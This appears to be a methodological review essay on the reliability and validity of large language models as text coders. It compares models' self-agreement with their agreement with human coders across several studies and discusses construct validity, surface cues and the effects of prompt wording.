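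For categories, majority voting is the counterpart of averaging, and it returns whichever code the model favors for each text. If a single run codes a text correctly 60 percent of the time, a vote over 11 runs is right about 75 percent of the time, but if a single run is right only 40 percent of the time, the vote is right about 25 percent of the time. Voting therefore raises accuracy on texts where the model favors the correct code and lowers it on the others. This is probably one reason why a vote over three runs improved the accuracy of Haldar and Hockenmaier's judges so little.

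Voting cannot correct errors that appear in every run. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, counted such errors in answers to science and trivia questions. They had each model answer every question once with random sampling off and 15 times at a temperature of 0.5, and they called an error self-consistent if all 16 answers were wrong and meant the same thing. Among nine models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, the larger ones made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many self-consistent errors as the smaller ones, or slightly more. Self-consistent errors, which repetition cannot reveal, therefore made up a larger share of the larger models' mistakes.

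Tan and colleagues also found that a detector based on disagreement between samples identified self-consistent errors no better than guessing, and sometimes worse. This follows almost directly from the definition, because the samples don't disagree when a model makes these errors. The growing share of such errors is more informative, but the models date from 2024 and the questions had known answers, so the proportions may differ for newer models and for coding texts.

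Similar evidence comes from text coding. In *Are generative AI text annotations systematically biased?*, Stolwijk, Boukes and Trilling (2025) compared 20 combinations of model and prompt with human codes for 2,459 replies to YouTube videos. When coding whether a reply was rational, most combinations matched the human code on 84 or 85 percent of replies. To find out whether the mismatches were random, the researchers simulated 20 coders who each departed from the human codes on a random 15 percent of replies. For nearly every reply, at least 13 of the 20 simulated coders gave the human code, so a majority vote would have recovered almost all the human codes. Only about 80 percent of replies received the human code from at least 13 of the 20 real combinations.

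The best-fitting simulation started from the models' most common answer, instead of the human code, and added random departures from it. It also set aside a fifth of the replies as easy, because every combination had matched the human code on them. Departures from the human code that 20 combinations share cannot be random variation between runs. Some could be mistakes by the human coders, which would also cause most of the models to disagree with the human code. Stolwijk and colleagues doubt that such mistakes explain the pattern, because they found similar results for easier concepts, such as whether a reply is conservative.

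Voting over different prompts or models can do more than voting over runs, because it also averages out the parts of *B* that differ between the prompts or models. Liu found that voting over ten wordings raised the agreement between different sets of wordings from 0.71 to 0.95 and accuracy by about 9 percent. *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026), a study of harmful social media posts about US elections, found that votes by several models generally agreed better with the human consensus than single models did, particularly when the models came from different families. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* found that voting across models raised alpha with the human coders by 0.07 on average, but cautions that more agreement need not mean more accuracy, since a majority can override a defensible minority reading.

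Voting across prompts or models does not remove errors they all share. Liu calls this "stubborn consistency" and illustrates it with 1,200 political statements that two models rated for truthfulness on a six-step scale. The models matched the fact-checkers' exact rating only about 30 percent of the time. But any two prompt wordings gave the same rating on just 46 to 71 percent of the statements, so the models were less consistent in this task than the term suggests.

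### A thousand comments

Yes-or-no codes don't fit the equation exactly. If the correct code is "yes", the only possible error is "no", so the errors are never independent of the concept. The Personality Project gives the example of sorting newly hatched chicks by sex, where every mistake means calling a male female or a female male. The conclusion about self-agreement doesn't depend on the equation, though, because simple counts are enough to show it.

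Suppose human coders mark 200 of 1,000 comments as appeals to authority. A model also marks 200, but the two sets share only 80 comments.

| | Humans: yes | Humans: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model: yes | 80 | 120 | 200 |
| Model: no | 120 | 680 | 800 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

The model and the humans agree on 760 comments, or 76 percent. By chance they would agree on 0.20 × 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.80 = 0.68, or 68 percent, so kappa is (0.76 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.25. The 120 comments that only the model marked might contain ordinary sourcing, such as ministries reporting figures. The 120 that it missed might cite friends and relatives, like the cousin who is a nurse.

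The researcher runs the model again. This time the model drops ten of the comments it marked before and adds ten new ones. The two runs agree on 980 comments, or 98 percent, and kappa between them is (0.98 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.94, which is excellent reliability by the usual conventions. The human coders found appeals to authority in exactly 20 percent of the comments, and so did the model in both runs. A researcher who checked only the model's self-agreement and its overall rate would see nothing wrong, although the human coders rejected most of the comments it marked.

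The first run's kappa with the humans limits the second run's, but both are poor. Depending on which comments changed codes, the second run has between 70 and 90 comments in common with the humans, for a kappa between 0.19 and 0.31. If the other 980 comments get the same code in every run, voting can affect only the 20 that changed. Even if voting gave all 20 the humans' codes, the model would agree with the humans on at most 780 comments.

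### Consistent judges with a position bias

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, measured self-agreement and position bias, a known systematic error, in the same models. They had 21 models read pairs of answers and pick the better one in each pair, at temperature zero. To measure self-agreement, which they call test–retest reliability, they repeated the judging three to five times and computed alpha across the runs. To measure position bias, they presented each pair in both orders and calculated how far the share of wins for the answer shown first was from one half, so a model that always picked that answer would score 0.5.

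Of the 16 judges that Norman and colleagues tested for both self-agreement and position bias, Alibaba's small model Qwen 3 8B had the highest self-agreement, 0.992, and the largest position bias, 0.192. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash was second on both, at 0.988 and 0.125. The researchers call this combination a "consistency–bias paradox", but one would expect it from the equation, because repeating a comparison keeps the answers in the same order and the effect of that order is therefore part of *B*. High self-agreement does not imply bias either, since Claude Opus 4.6 had a self-agreement of 0.958 and a position bias of only 0.004.

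The exact size of the bias is uncertain. Qwen changed its verdict on 18.9 percent of pairs when the order was reversed. If every verdict named a winner, the position bias could be at most half that, about 0.095, so ties or some other detail of the counting must explain the higher figure. On either measure, the order of the answers influenced many verdicts, and the self-agreement of 0.992 did not reveal this.

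A judge with a strong position bias must also be fairly consistent, so Norman and colleagues are not quite right to call position bias and self-agreement "mathematically orthogonal", which would mean that neither constrains the other. Suppose there are no ties and the judge picks the first answer a share 0.5 + *b* of the time. Two runs agree least often when every verdict has this same probability *p* of favoring the first answer, and they then agree on a share *p*² + (1 − *p*)² = 0.5 + 2*b*² of verdicts. This minimum is 82 percent if *b* is 0.4, and 100 percent if *b* is 0.5, because the judge then always picks the first answer.

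At the levels of bias in the study, though, the constraint hardly matters. A bias of 0.192 guarantees only 57 percent agreement between runs, compared with 50 percent for coin tosses, so Qwen's near-perfect consistency must have other causes. The paper's appendix gives bias and consistency figures for 17 judges. The two measures correlate at about 0.5, but at only about 0.05 when Qwen and Gemini 2.5 Flash are excluded.

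The study also shows how self-agreement relates to accuracy. One of its sets of pairs, JudgeBench, labels answers by objective correctness in areas such as mathematics and programming, so its reference labels are harder to dispute than those in most text coding.

| Judge on JudgeBench | Self-agreement (alpha) | Kappa with the correct labels |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.979 | 0.289 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.974 | 0.875 |
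| GPT-4o-mini | 0.896 | 0.325 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.878 | 0.715 |

Qwen was the most consistent judge, so someone choosing by self-agreement alone would have picked it, but it had the third-lowest kappa of all 21 models. MiniMax M2.7, one of the least consistent judges, had the fifth-highest. Self-agreement was still some guide to kappa, with a correlation of about 0.3 across the 17 judges and about 0.6 with Qwen left out.

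Rerunning the judge did not expose its position bias because the order of the answers was the same in every run. A model that codes one comment at a time has no first or second answer to favor, but the order of the categories in the codebook, the examples in the prompt and the words of the comment are also the same in every run, so any error they cause will recur. Such errors may be harder to find than position bias. The order of two answers should make no difference, so swapping them exposes the bias even if nobody knows which answer is better. By contrast, a researcher has to suspect that a model counts every mention of a health ministry as an appeal to authority before designing a change to the text that would expose that error.

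## How far self-consistent models depart from human coders

Several studies have had a model code the same texts twice and have compared its codes with those of human coders. Together, these comparisons show how much of the model's disagreement with the human coders would recur if it coded the texts again.

### Seventy-two codes for educators' messages

Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Quality*, made both comparisons with an unusually large codebook. They coded 2,560 messages that school educators had sent to an AI platform, according to the kind of help the educators requested. The codebook has 72 codes, such as "Grading" and "Unit Planning". A message can receive any number of codes, and most receive one or two.

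Three people with training in education completed three rounds of calibration, in which they discussed their codes and recorded decisions on borderline cases. Working independently, all three then coded a shared set of about 285 messages. They also wrote the definitions used in the models' prompt. Five models coded each message in a separate request, at temperature zero or the nearest setting the provider allowed.

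Four of the five models then coded the messages again. Kappa between a model's two runs ranged from 0.871 to 0.995. The average Jaccard similarity was 0.30 between models and people, compared with about 0.52 between two people.

A kappa of 0.995 and a Jaccard of 0.30 are not directly comparable because kappa and Jaccard have different scales. When codes are rare and both statistics come from the same pooled decisions, kappa is close to 2*J*/(1 + *J*), where *J* is Jaccard. A Jaccard of 0.30 then corresponds to a kappa of about 0.46, and 0.52 to about 0.68. The conversion is rough because Liu and colleagues averaged Jaccard over messages, but it suggests that the models' self-agreement was well above both converted values.

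Exact match, the share of messages that receive the same set of codes both times, allows a like-for-like comparison. The models matched their own first run on 71.1 to 99.2 percent of messages but matched the human coders on 13.5 to 17.6 percent. Exact match is a strict measure, since if one coder assigns "Grading" and another assigns "Grading" and "Learning Standards Alignment", Jaccard is 0.5 but the sets don't match. Two people with a Jaccard of 0.52 wouldn't match each other on every message either.

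These figures limit how much of the disagreement could come from random variation between runs. Even the model closest to the human coders differed from them on 82 percent of messages, while the least stable model changed its codes between runs on only 29 percent. So each of the four models must have repeated codes that differed from the human coders' on about half the messages or more. For the most stable model, the share was over 80 percent.

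This shows a stable difference between how the models and the people coded the messages, but it doesn't show whose codes were better.

### Where the models and the people diverged

| Model | Exact match with people | Jaccard with people | Share of the model's codes that people also assigned | Share of people's codes that the model found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 17.6% | 0.34 | 47% | 47% |
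| GPT-5.5 | 16.7% | 0.33 | 45% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 14.0% | 0.32 | 42% | 50% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.5% | 0.28 | 40% | 42% |
| GPT-4o | 14.3% | 0.23 | 50% | 27% |

The first three models in the table assigned 1.64 to 2.10 codes per message, not far above the people's average of 1.52. They differed from the people mainly in which codes they chose. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, under-coded, leaving 40.7 percent of messages without any code, while people left only 2.2 percent. When GPT-4o assigned a code, people agreed about half the time, more often than for any other model, but it missed almost three quarters of the codes that people assigned. Its exact match was nearly the same as Claude Opus's, so readers could not tell from exact match alone how differently the two models coded.

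Only eight codes had an average Jaccard similarity above 0.4 between the models' coding and people's. They include "Grading" (0.63) and "Generate Feedback to Students" (0.57), which educators tend to ask for explicitly. About 35 codes scored below 0.2. "Non-Educational" scored 0.05 and "Professional Development Needs" 0.03, although people or models used each of these codes often.

Jaccard similarity between pairs of models ranged from 0.37 to 0.68, so even the least similar pair agreed more than any model did with the human coders. Liu and colleagues also counted how often human coders had assigned a message the same code as at least one of the models.

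| Models that assigned the code | People also assigned it |
|---|---|
| All five | 63.0% |
| Four | 48.5% |
| Three | 31.4% |
| Two | 22.4% |
| Only one | 12.2% |

Agreement among models therefore helped predict which codes people would assign, but people had not assigned 37 percent of the codes that all five models chose. Of the codes that people did assign, 32 percent were chosen by none of the models.

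The models' stated confidence partly predicted these differences. Human coders had also assigned 66 percent of the codes that models gave with a confidence of 0.9 or more, but only 29 percent of those below 0.7. For Claude Opus, this share rose steadily from 17 percent at its lowest confidence to 83 percent at its highest. Gemini's stated confidence was much less informative because it was rarely low.

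### A blind expert's preferences

To find out whose codes were better, Liu and colleagues asked an education researcher to compare pairs of code sets for the same message. The researcher had school teaching experience and had not taken part in the coding. They didn't know whether a person or a model had produced each set, and could prefer either one, accept both or reject both. Of the 855 pairs, 555 compared a person's codes with a model's.

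The expert chose a winner in 515 of those 555 pairs, preferring the person's codes in 51.5 percent and the model's in 48.5 percent. A difference this small could easily arise by chance (*p* = 0.54). The 95 percent confidence interval for the human share runs from 47 to 56 percent, so the result is compatible with a slight preference for models or a modest one for people.

The near-tie depends on which models were in the comparison. Claude Opus won 58.8 percent of its decided contests with people, Gemini 57.8, GPT-5.5 49.1, GPT-4o 39.8 and Claude Haiku 37.3. Without GPT-4o and Haiku, the models would have won 55 percent. Liu and colleagues describe those two as significantly worse than people, but neither difference would remain significant after a standard correction for testing five models.

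GPT-4o and Haiku were also the two models that agreed least with the people. Across these five models, agreement with people roughly predicted which ones the expert preferred, despite the paper's title, "Agreement Is Not Quality".

Liu and colleagues also ranked all eight coders with a Bradley–Terry model, which uses the results of pairwise contests to give each contestant *i* a strength *s*ᵢ:

probability that *i* beats *j* = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*s*ᵢ − *s*ⱼ)))

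Claude Opus came first with a strength of 0.351, and the best human coder had 0.288, so Opus would have a 52 percent chance of winning a contest between them. GPT-4o came last at −0.524, so Opus would have a 71 percent chance of beating it. Choosing between Opus and GPT-4o therefore mattered more than choosing between Opus and the best human coder.

The overall result also combines opposite results for different codes. For each code, the next table shows how often the expert preferred the set that included it when the other set did not.

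| Code | Only the model applied it | Only the person applied it |
|---|---|---|
| Inquiry and Deep Questions | 65% | 23% |
| English language arts skills | 61% | 30% |
| Entire Lesson Planning | 56% | 32% |
| Special Education | 64% | 64% |
| Multimedia Use for Instruction | 35% | 71% |
| Tiered Scaffolding | 27% | 86% |
| Generate Summative Assessments | 21% | 75% |

Liu and colleagues conclude that people applied the first three codes too sparingly and models applied the last three too freely. Among the codes on which models and people agreed poorly, they count 12 where the expert favored the models and 15 where the expert favored the people. These lists are tentative because half the codes had 18 or fewer contested pairs, so chance alone would put some codes on each list. The expert also chose between whole sets of codes, so a code gets credit whenever its set wins, even if a different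 code decided the choice.

The study used a single expert, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that another might have sided with the human coders. The expert had not taken part in the coders' calibration, and so may have mistaken a narrow reading the coders deliberately agreed on for an oversight. The results also come from one codebook and one platform. Two of the seven authors work for an AI company, Colleague AI. Hiding the source of each set protects the individual judgments from any bias from that connection, but not the choice of models or the interpretation of the results.

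### Equally stable models at different distances from people

Bojić, Zagovora and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing large language models and human annotators in latent content analysis*, used ratings instead of categories. They had 33 people, most of them with doctorates, rate 100 short texts from 1 to 5, with 25 texts each for sentiment, political leaning, emotional intensity and sarcasm. Seven models rated the same texts on three consecutive evenings in August 2024. GPT-4o did so with two different prompts, which makes eight variants.

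The researchers measured each variant's stability with the intraclass correlation, the share of variation in ratings that comes from differences between texts rather than changes between evenings. For emotional intensity, it was at least 0.966 for every variant. But the models' average rating was 3.19, compared with 3.44 for people.

| Rater | Stability over three evenings | Average emotional intensity |
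|---|---|---|
| 33 people | | 3.44 |
| GPT-4 | 0.982 | 3.43 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.993 | 3.39 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.996 | 3.28 |
| GPT-4o | 0.983 | 3.24 |
| Mixtral | 0.989 | 3.07 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.966 | 3.07 |
| GPT-4o, role-playing three raters | 0.979 | 3.05 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.976 | 3.00 |

GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 were almost equally stable, but GPT-4's average emotion rating was within 0.01 of the human average, while GPT-3.5's was 0.44 below it. A researcher could not tell from the stability figures which model rated emotion more like people.

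The evidence that models in general rate emotion lower than people do is weaker than it looks. Bojić and colleagues report a large difference (0.88 standard deviations, *p* < 0.001), but their sample sizes imply that they counted each variant's ratings from three evenings as coming from three separate raters. Those ratings were nearly identical, so the repeats add little independent evidence. When the researchers compared each variant with people separately, only GPT-3.5, Mixtral and Gemini rated emotion significantly lower.

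A model's average rating can also match the human coders' average when its ratings of individual texts do not match theirs. GPT-4 might have rated some texts too high and others too low, with the errors cancelling out in the average. GPT-3.5's average could differ from the human one because it misrated every text by the same amount in the same direction, which would leave the order of the texts unchanged.

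The models were much less stable on sarcasm, where the intraclass correlation ranged from −0.07 to 0.84. People also disagreed about sarcasm, with an alpha of only 0.25. Some of the models' low correlations may reflect how the statistic works. When ratings barely differ between texts, even small changes between evenings lower the correlation, and Llama rated nearly every text in the sarcasm set at about 4.

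### Departures that depend on the concept

A model can agree closely with human coders on one concept and poorly on another. In *Using LLMs to Identify Indicators of Persistence from Students' Dialogues*, Ober, Zhang and colleagues studied conversations in which 107 middle-school students, all English learners, worked on mathematics problems with a simulated teacher and classmates. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, each at four temperatures, coded more than 10,000 turns for signs of five psychological constructs. The models repeated the task about two months later, a much longer interval than in most tests of this kind. Overall kappa between the two rounds was 0.865 to 0.890. The table gives kappa for each construct, with ranges across the models and temperatures.

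| Construct | Model with itself | Two people | Model with a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-efficacy (belief in one's own ability) | 0.79 to 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.14 to 0.42 |
| Interest | 0.76 to 0.89 | 0.68 | −0.28 to 0.20 |
| Persistence | 0.70 to 0.82 | 0.51 | 0.04 to 0.43 |
| Perceived challenge | 0.83 to 0.89 | 0.00 | 0.00 to 0.01 |
| Prior knowledge, skills and attitudes | 0.80 to 0.83 | undefined | 0.00 |

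The models were at least as consistent on perceived challenge as on any other construct, but their agreement with people on it was close to zero. Kappa is always zero when one coder never uses a code and the other does, so the counts show the difference more clearly. Neither person ever coded prior knowledge, and only one coded perceived challenge, 14 times. At temperature zero, GPT-4o found prior knowledge in 1,485 messages and perceived challenge in 1,647. The people coded prior knowledge only when a message referred to something learned outside the task, while the models seem to have counted correct answers to the questions.

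On interest, the lowest kappa was −0.28, so GPT-4o mini and one of the human coders agreed less often than chance would predict. On persistence, the two human coders also differed from each other. One counted hesitant statements beginning "I think…", and the other required explicit effort, such as "let me try again". The models counted students' questions to the simulated characters.

Ober and colleagues argue that when a model agrees with itself but not with human coders, the construct may need a better definition and the model has not necessarily failed. This is plausible for persistence, where the two human coders also disagreed with each other. It is less convincing for self-efficacy, which they coded consistently, with a kappa of 0.89, while no model's kappa with either coder exceeded 0.42. However, the coders had discussed their decisions and revised their instructions together, so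 they may have shared an understanding that the models' prompt did not contain.

The type of concept also made a large difference in *Large Language Models Struggle with Ethnographic Text Annotation* (Goodall, Shilton and colleagues, 2026). Seven models read 567 descriptions of rituals from 73 cultures and looked for features such as dancing, fasting or psychological discomfort. The researchers scored them with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of the reference codes a model finds with the share of its codes that match the reference. On the main set of 115 features, the best average was 0.41. The best models scored above 0.60 on the purpose of a ritual and on movements such as dancing, which the texts usually state outright. Scores were below 0.30 for features a reader has to infer, such as how aroused the participants were.

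Two people had coded each text for six kinds of synchronized behavior, so Goodall and colleagues could compare the models with human agreement. People agreed almost perfectly on synchronized singing, with a kappa of 0.92, while the best model had an F1 of 0.75. On dancing, the best model's F1 equaled the human kappa of 0.79. The researchers describe this as matching human reliability, but F1 is never lower than kappa for the same codes, so the model probably did somewhat worse than the people. People tended to miss features, while most models tended to report features that were not in the reference codes.

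Goodall and colleagues ran four of the models ten times and took the most common answer, which typically added only 0.01 to 0.02 to F1. Answers that recurred in more than nine runs out of ten were correct 81 percent of the time, compared with 68 percent for answers that recurred in half the runs or fewer. Self-agreement therefore predicted accuracy somewhat, more so for GPT-OSS, an open-weight model from OpenAI (a correlation of 0.36), and not at all for the small Llama 3.2 (−0.01). But about 84 percent of the features were absent, so a coder who always answered "absent" would have been right more often than even the models' most consistent answers.

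### From 36 to 99 percent

Kempny, Frings and colleagues (2026), in *The use and methodological reporting of large language models in qualitative research*, reviewed 75 studies published up to May 2025 and found agreement between models and human coders ranging from 36 to 99 percent. In one of those studies, which used Japanese interviews, ChatGPT-4's agreement with people was more than 80 percent for descriptive themes such as "personal experience", but only about 30 percent for themes like "fate". In another, better prompts raised kappa from 0.47 to 0.79.

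The range doesn't estimate how a typical model performs, because the studies used different tasks and different ways of checking the codes, and the review did not assess the studies' quality. Only 13 of the 75 studies reported the temperature, so a self-agreement figure would also be hard to interpret for most of them.

Overall percent agreement can also be high even when agreement varies widely from code to code. In *Large Language Model–Assisted Thematic Coding in Medical Education Research*, GPT-4o applied 49 codes to 48 interview excerpts and agreed with people on 96 percent of decisions. The average kappa was 0.71, which many researchers would accept, but kappa for individual codes ranged from 0 to 1.

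Models sometimes differ from people no more than people differ from each other. Nakamura and colleagues replicated 14 political science tasks. On the seven where human coders agreed most, the coders had an average alpha of 0.61, and 12 of the 13 models agreed with them at 0.47 to 0.64. On the other seven, the coders agreed with each other at only 0.28, and the same 12 models scored 0.29 to 0.44. Models also tended to disagree with coders on the same texts where coders disagreed with each other. On the seven more reliable tasks, models matched a given coder on about 89 percent of texts when the other two coders agreed, and on 66 percent when they did not.

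These results seem to conflict with those of Liu and colleagues, where people agreed with each other much more than with any model. However, Liu and colleagues' coders had trained together, while Nakamura and colleagues' had not. In the focus-group study by Hill and colleagues, researchers who had only the written rules differed from the panel about as much as the models did. Models may therefore differ from a trained team roughly as much as untrained people would. The three studies can't confirm this, because they also differ in other ways, including the number of codes. To test it, researchers would need to give trained people, untrained people and models the same texts and codebook.

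## How a model can apply a different concept from the codebook's

A model that codes texts differently from trained coders in the same way on every run may be applying a different concept from the codebook's. Psychologists faced this problem long before language models existed, because a personality test can give stable scores for a trait other than the one it is named after.

### Construct validity

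In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) explain how to evaluate a measure when no available outcome shows what the correct score is. On their account, a construct such as anxiety gets its meaning from the laws in which it occurs. They call the system of laws a nomological network. The laws can connect constructs with each other, constructs with things people can observe, or observations with each other. A researcher validates a test by using the network to make predictions about the test's scores and then checking those predictions.

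Their example is an imaginary test that supposedly measures proneness to anxiety. Its scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. Either anxiety or academic ambition could explain this correlation. In further studies, the scores correlate at 0.45 with friends' ratings of tenseness and at 0.68 with an established anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or career aims. If the test measured ambition, its scores should correlate with social class and career aims, so the researcher can fairly safely reject that explanation.

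In content analysis, the construct is usually a property of a text rather than a person, and the instrument is the coder together with the codebook. If a set of codes captures appeals to authority, a theory of argument might predict that those codes appear more often in disputes about vaccines than in disputes about football.

Cronbach and Meehl say that high stability can count for or against a measure, depending on the theory of what it measures. A test of passing moods that gives the same score all year is probably not measuring moods. A comment doesn't change between two runs of a model, so its codes should be stable whatever they capture. Their stability therefore cannot help a researcher determine which concept the model is applying.

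Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, writes that a measure can fail by leaving out part of the construct or by containing "excess reliable variance" from something else. This variance is the stable deviation *B* in the earlier equation. The substantive aspect, one of Messick's six aspects of construct validity, requires evidence that people taking a test go through the processes that the theory describes. For example, if a mathematics question contains a stray clue, students can answer it correctly without doing any mathematics. The equivalent evidence for a coder would show that the coder checks the features that define the concept.

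### A cue in place of the concept

Consider two comments:

- "According to Dr Alvarez's receptionist, the clinic closes at five."
- "My grandmother kept bees for fifty years and never put vinegar on a sting, so don't."

The first comment contains a title and the words "according to", but it doesn't argue for anything. The second contains neither, but relies entirely on the grandmother's standing. A model that relies on titles and "according to" will code both comments wrongly every time. It may still match human coders on most of a collection, because people who appeal to authority often use those words. Words that tend to accompany a concept but aren't part of its definition are called surface cues.

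The classic demonstration of this kind of shortcut is *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2019), by McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, which Pita (2026) recounts in *Correct Codes for the Wrong Reasons?* McCoy and colleagues trained several models, including the early language model BERT, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. A model can often get ordinary examples right by answering "yes" whenever the two sentences share most of their words. The researchers then built pairs for which this rule fails, like "The nurse was thanked by the patient" and "The nurse thanked the patient". The models' accuracy fell below 10 percent, while expert human annotators reached 97 percent. Guessing would have given 50 percent, so the models were consistently applying the wrong rule.

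BERT is far weaker than current models, and the task is simpler than most text coding, so the experiment shows that the mechanism exists but not how common it is now. Later evidence from text coding is less direct. In a study Pita describes, Hou and colleagues (2024) had GPT models code students' notes on a reading. In one prompt, they instructed the model to identify original arguments by checking for words such as "think" and "believe". A coder needs the reading to judge whether an argument is original, but adding it to the prompt lowered accuracy. Pita infers that the model was relying on surface features. That is plausible, but the researchers had written those features into the prompt, and a longer prompt can lower accuracy for other reasons.

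### The label in place of the definition

Another comment might read, "Evolutionary biologists agree that whales descend from land mammals, so your pastor is wrong." This is an appeal to authority under the Joint Research Centre's codebook, because the definition includes genuine experts. In many textbooks, "appeal to authority" is the name of a fallacy, and citing biologists on evolution would not count. The textbook sense appears many times in a model's training data. If the model answers "no" for this comment, it may be applying the textbook sense even though the prompt contains the codebook's definition.

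Models already have concepts of many constructs before they read a codebook. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) reviews evidence that researchers can detect moral concepts such as care in a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text. The paper also calls these representations "brittle and biased". A model's concept of care can therefore differ from the codebook's.

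*Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022), by Min and colleagues, examined whether examples in a prompt override what a model already associates with a label. According to Pita, the researchers replaced the correct answers in the examples with randomly chosen ones, and none of the twelve model set-ups lost more than 5 percent in performance. The models evidently did not need the examples to learn which answer went with which text. Like the experiment with BERT, this one used simple language tasks and older models. It also tested examples rather than definitions.

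Halterman and Keith (2024), in *Codebook LLMs*, point out that there is little evidence on whether models follow the definitions in real codebooks. They assembled three codebooks from political science, covering protests, political violence and party manifestos, with the original texts and human codes. In their five-stage procedure, researchers first prepare the codebook so that both people and models can use it, then check whether the model has the basic capabilities that the codebook requires. Only then do they measure its accuracy, analyze its errors and, if necessary, train it further. Halterman and Keith demonstrated the procedure on openly available models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. Pita cites their work, along with another study, for the finding that more instruction can even make a model less consistent. A model may therefore fail to apply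 a definition even when the prompt states it in detail.

### When the prompt changes the measure

A change in the prompt can also change which concept a model applies. The best-documented case comes from moral foundations theory, which holds that people's moral judgments rest on a small number of basic concerns. For *The Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus*, Trager, Ziabari and colleagues (2022) collected 16,123 Reddit comments and had at least three trained students code each one for six such concerns. One of these concerns, authority, covers both deference to legitimate authorities and high-status people and resentment of hierarchy, so it differs from the appeal to authority in the running example. By majority vote, the students found authority in 1,047 comments and care, a concern about harm to others, in 2,032.

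A researcher might ask a model only whether the comment "Macron should have listened to the unions" expresses the authority foundation. The model may answer "no", because nobody in the comment obeys or rebels. If the researcher instead lists all the foundations and asks which ones apply, the model may pick authority, because a president fits that category better than any other on the list.

Three studies prompted models about moral foundations in different ways. Rathje, Mirea and colleagues (2024), in *GPT is an effective tool for multilingual psychological text analysis*, asked GPT-4 a separate yes-or-no question about each foundation, with a definition. Bulla, De Giorgis and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models meet moral values*, tried asking about all the foundations in one prompt. Abdurahman, Atari and colleagues (2024), in *Perils and opportunities in using large language models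 in psychological research*, gave ChatGPT the same task with and without worked examples. Pita collects their results for the authority foundation.

| Study | Prompt | Result for authority |
|---|---|---|
| Rathje and colleagues | One question per foundation | GPT-4 found 15% of the comments that people had marked |
| Bulla and colleagues | All foundations together | People had marked only 13% to 19% of the comments that GPT-4 marked |
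| Abdurahman and colleagues | No examples | ChatGPT used the code 96% more often than people |
| Abdurahman and colleagues | With examples | ChatGPT used the code 38% less often than people |

Pita concludes that the first prompt made GPT-4 under-code authority and the second made it over-code. The first two rows do not establish this by themselves, because they report different statistics. The first row gives recall, the share of people's codes that the model also assigned. The second gives precision, the share of the model's codes that people also assigned. Recall and precision could both be 15 percent for the same set of codes, and the model would then have assigned authority exactly as often as people did.

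Other figures suggest that Pita is right about the direction. Rathje and colleagues report an accuracy of at least 0.899 for every foundation. If they compared GPT-4 with the majority vote, that accuracy means GPT-4 marked fewer than 900 comments for authority, while people marked 1,047. Pita reports that Bulla and colleagues' best model had an F1 of 0.25 on authority. If that model's precision was 0.19, it found about 37 percent of the comments that people had marked, and marked nearly twice as many comments as people did.

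These two studies differed in more than the prompt, though. Bulla and colleagues left out some comments, including those on French politics and those whose coders were unsure, leaving 5,594. The effect of adding examples is clearer within Abdurahman and colleagues' study, because the model and the 2,983 posts stayed the same. Without examples, the odds that ChatGPT called a post moral were about 13 times those for human coders. With examples, its odds of calling a post non-moral were nearly twice theirs. If people had found moral language in a third of the posts, ChatGPT would have found it in about 87 percent without examples and 21 percent with them.

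Pita argues that care stayed stable under the same prompt changes, so the swings in authority are unlikely to come from random noise or the difficulty of the task. Trager and colleagues' tests of two small models (about 8 billion parameters each) contradict the claim that care stayed stable. The table gives F1 scores for coding without examples.

| Model | Care, asked separately | Care, asked with the rest | Authority, asked separately | Authority, asked with the rest |
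|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| Ministral | 0.24 | 0.41 | 0.09 | 0.22 |

Asking about all the foundations together made Llama worse at coding care and Ministral much better. The same change to a prompt can therefore help one model and harm another, even on a code that is not among the hardest for models.

Rerunning either prompt would probably not have revealed any of this. Rathje and colleagues ran GPT-4 Turbo twice, a day apart, and the kappa between the runs was 0.93 to 0.99, although they tested sentiment in eight African languages, not moral foundations.

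### Pita's argument

Pita uses these mechanisms to argue that agreement with human coders cannot validate a model, because agreement compares only the codes, not how the model reached them. This limitation matters little for a code such as positive or negative sentiment, which a coder can mostly judge from the words, but it matters more for a code such as care, which requires a coder to judge how the parts of a text are related, including who is suffering and what the writer thinks about it.

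Pita adopts Messick's substantive aspect as a requirement for codes of the second kind. These codes are valid measures only if the coding process tests the relations that the theory specifies. Pita calls a coder that reaches its codes in some other way "theory-naive", no matter how detailed its codebook is or how often it is right.

Suppose a boy and a robot find an inscription in a cave about three people who died there. The robot classifies it as a warning because it contains words about death. The boy has learned that a warning turns readers away from the dead, while a consecration keeps the dead present. This inscription contains an instruction to follow the names of the dead, so he classifies it as a consecration. Even if the robot had agreed with the boy about every inscription, its answers would not show whether it had considered how each text relates the reader to the dead.

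Pita argues that improving the prompt does not solve the problem. A fuller definition specifies what the model should check but doesn't show that the model checked it. If the model explains its reasoning, the reasons it gives for a code may not be the ones that produced it. Pita divides what remains hidden into three "opacities".

| Opacity | What the researcher cannot see | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|
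| Definitional | Which components of the concept the coder is using | Turn each component into a separate instruction |
| Inferential | What evidence supports the judgment on each component | Require a quotation from the text for each judgment |
| Compositional | How the judgments combine into a code | State the combining rule as a formula |

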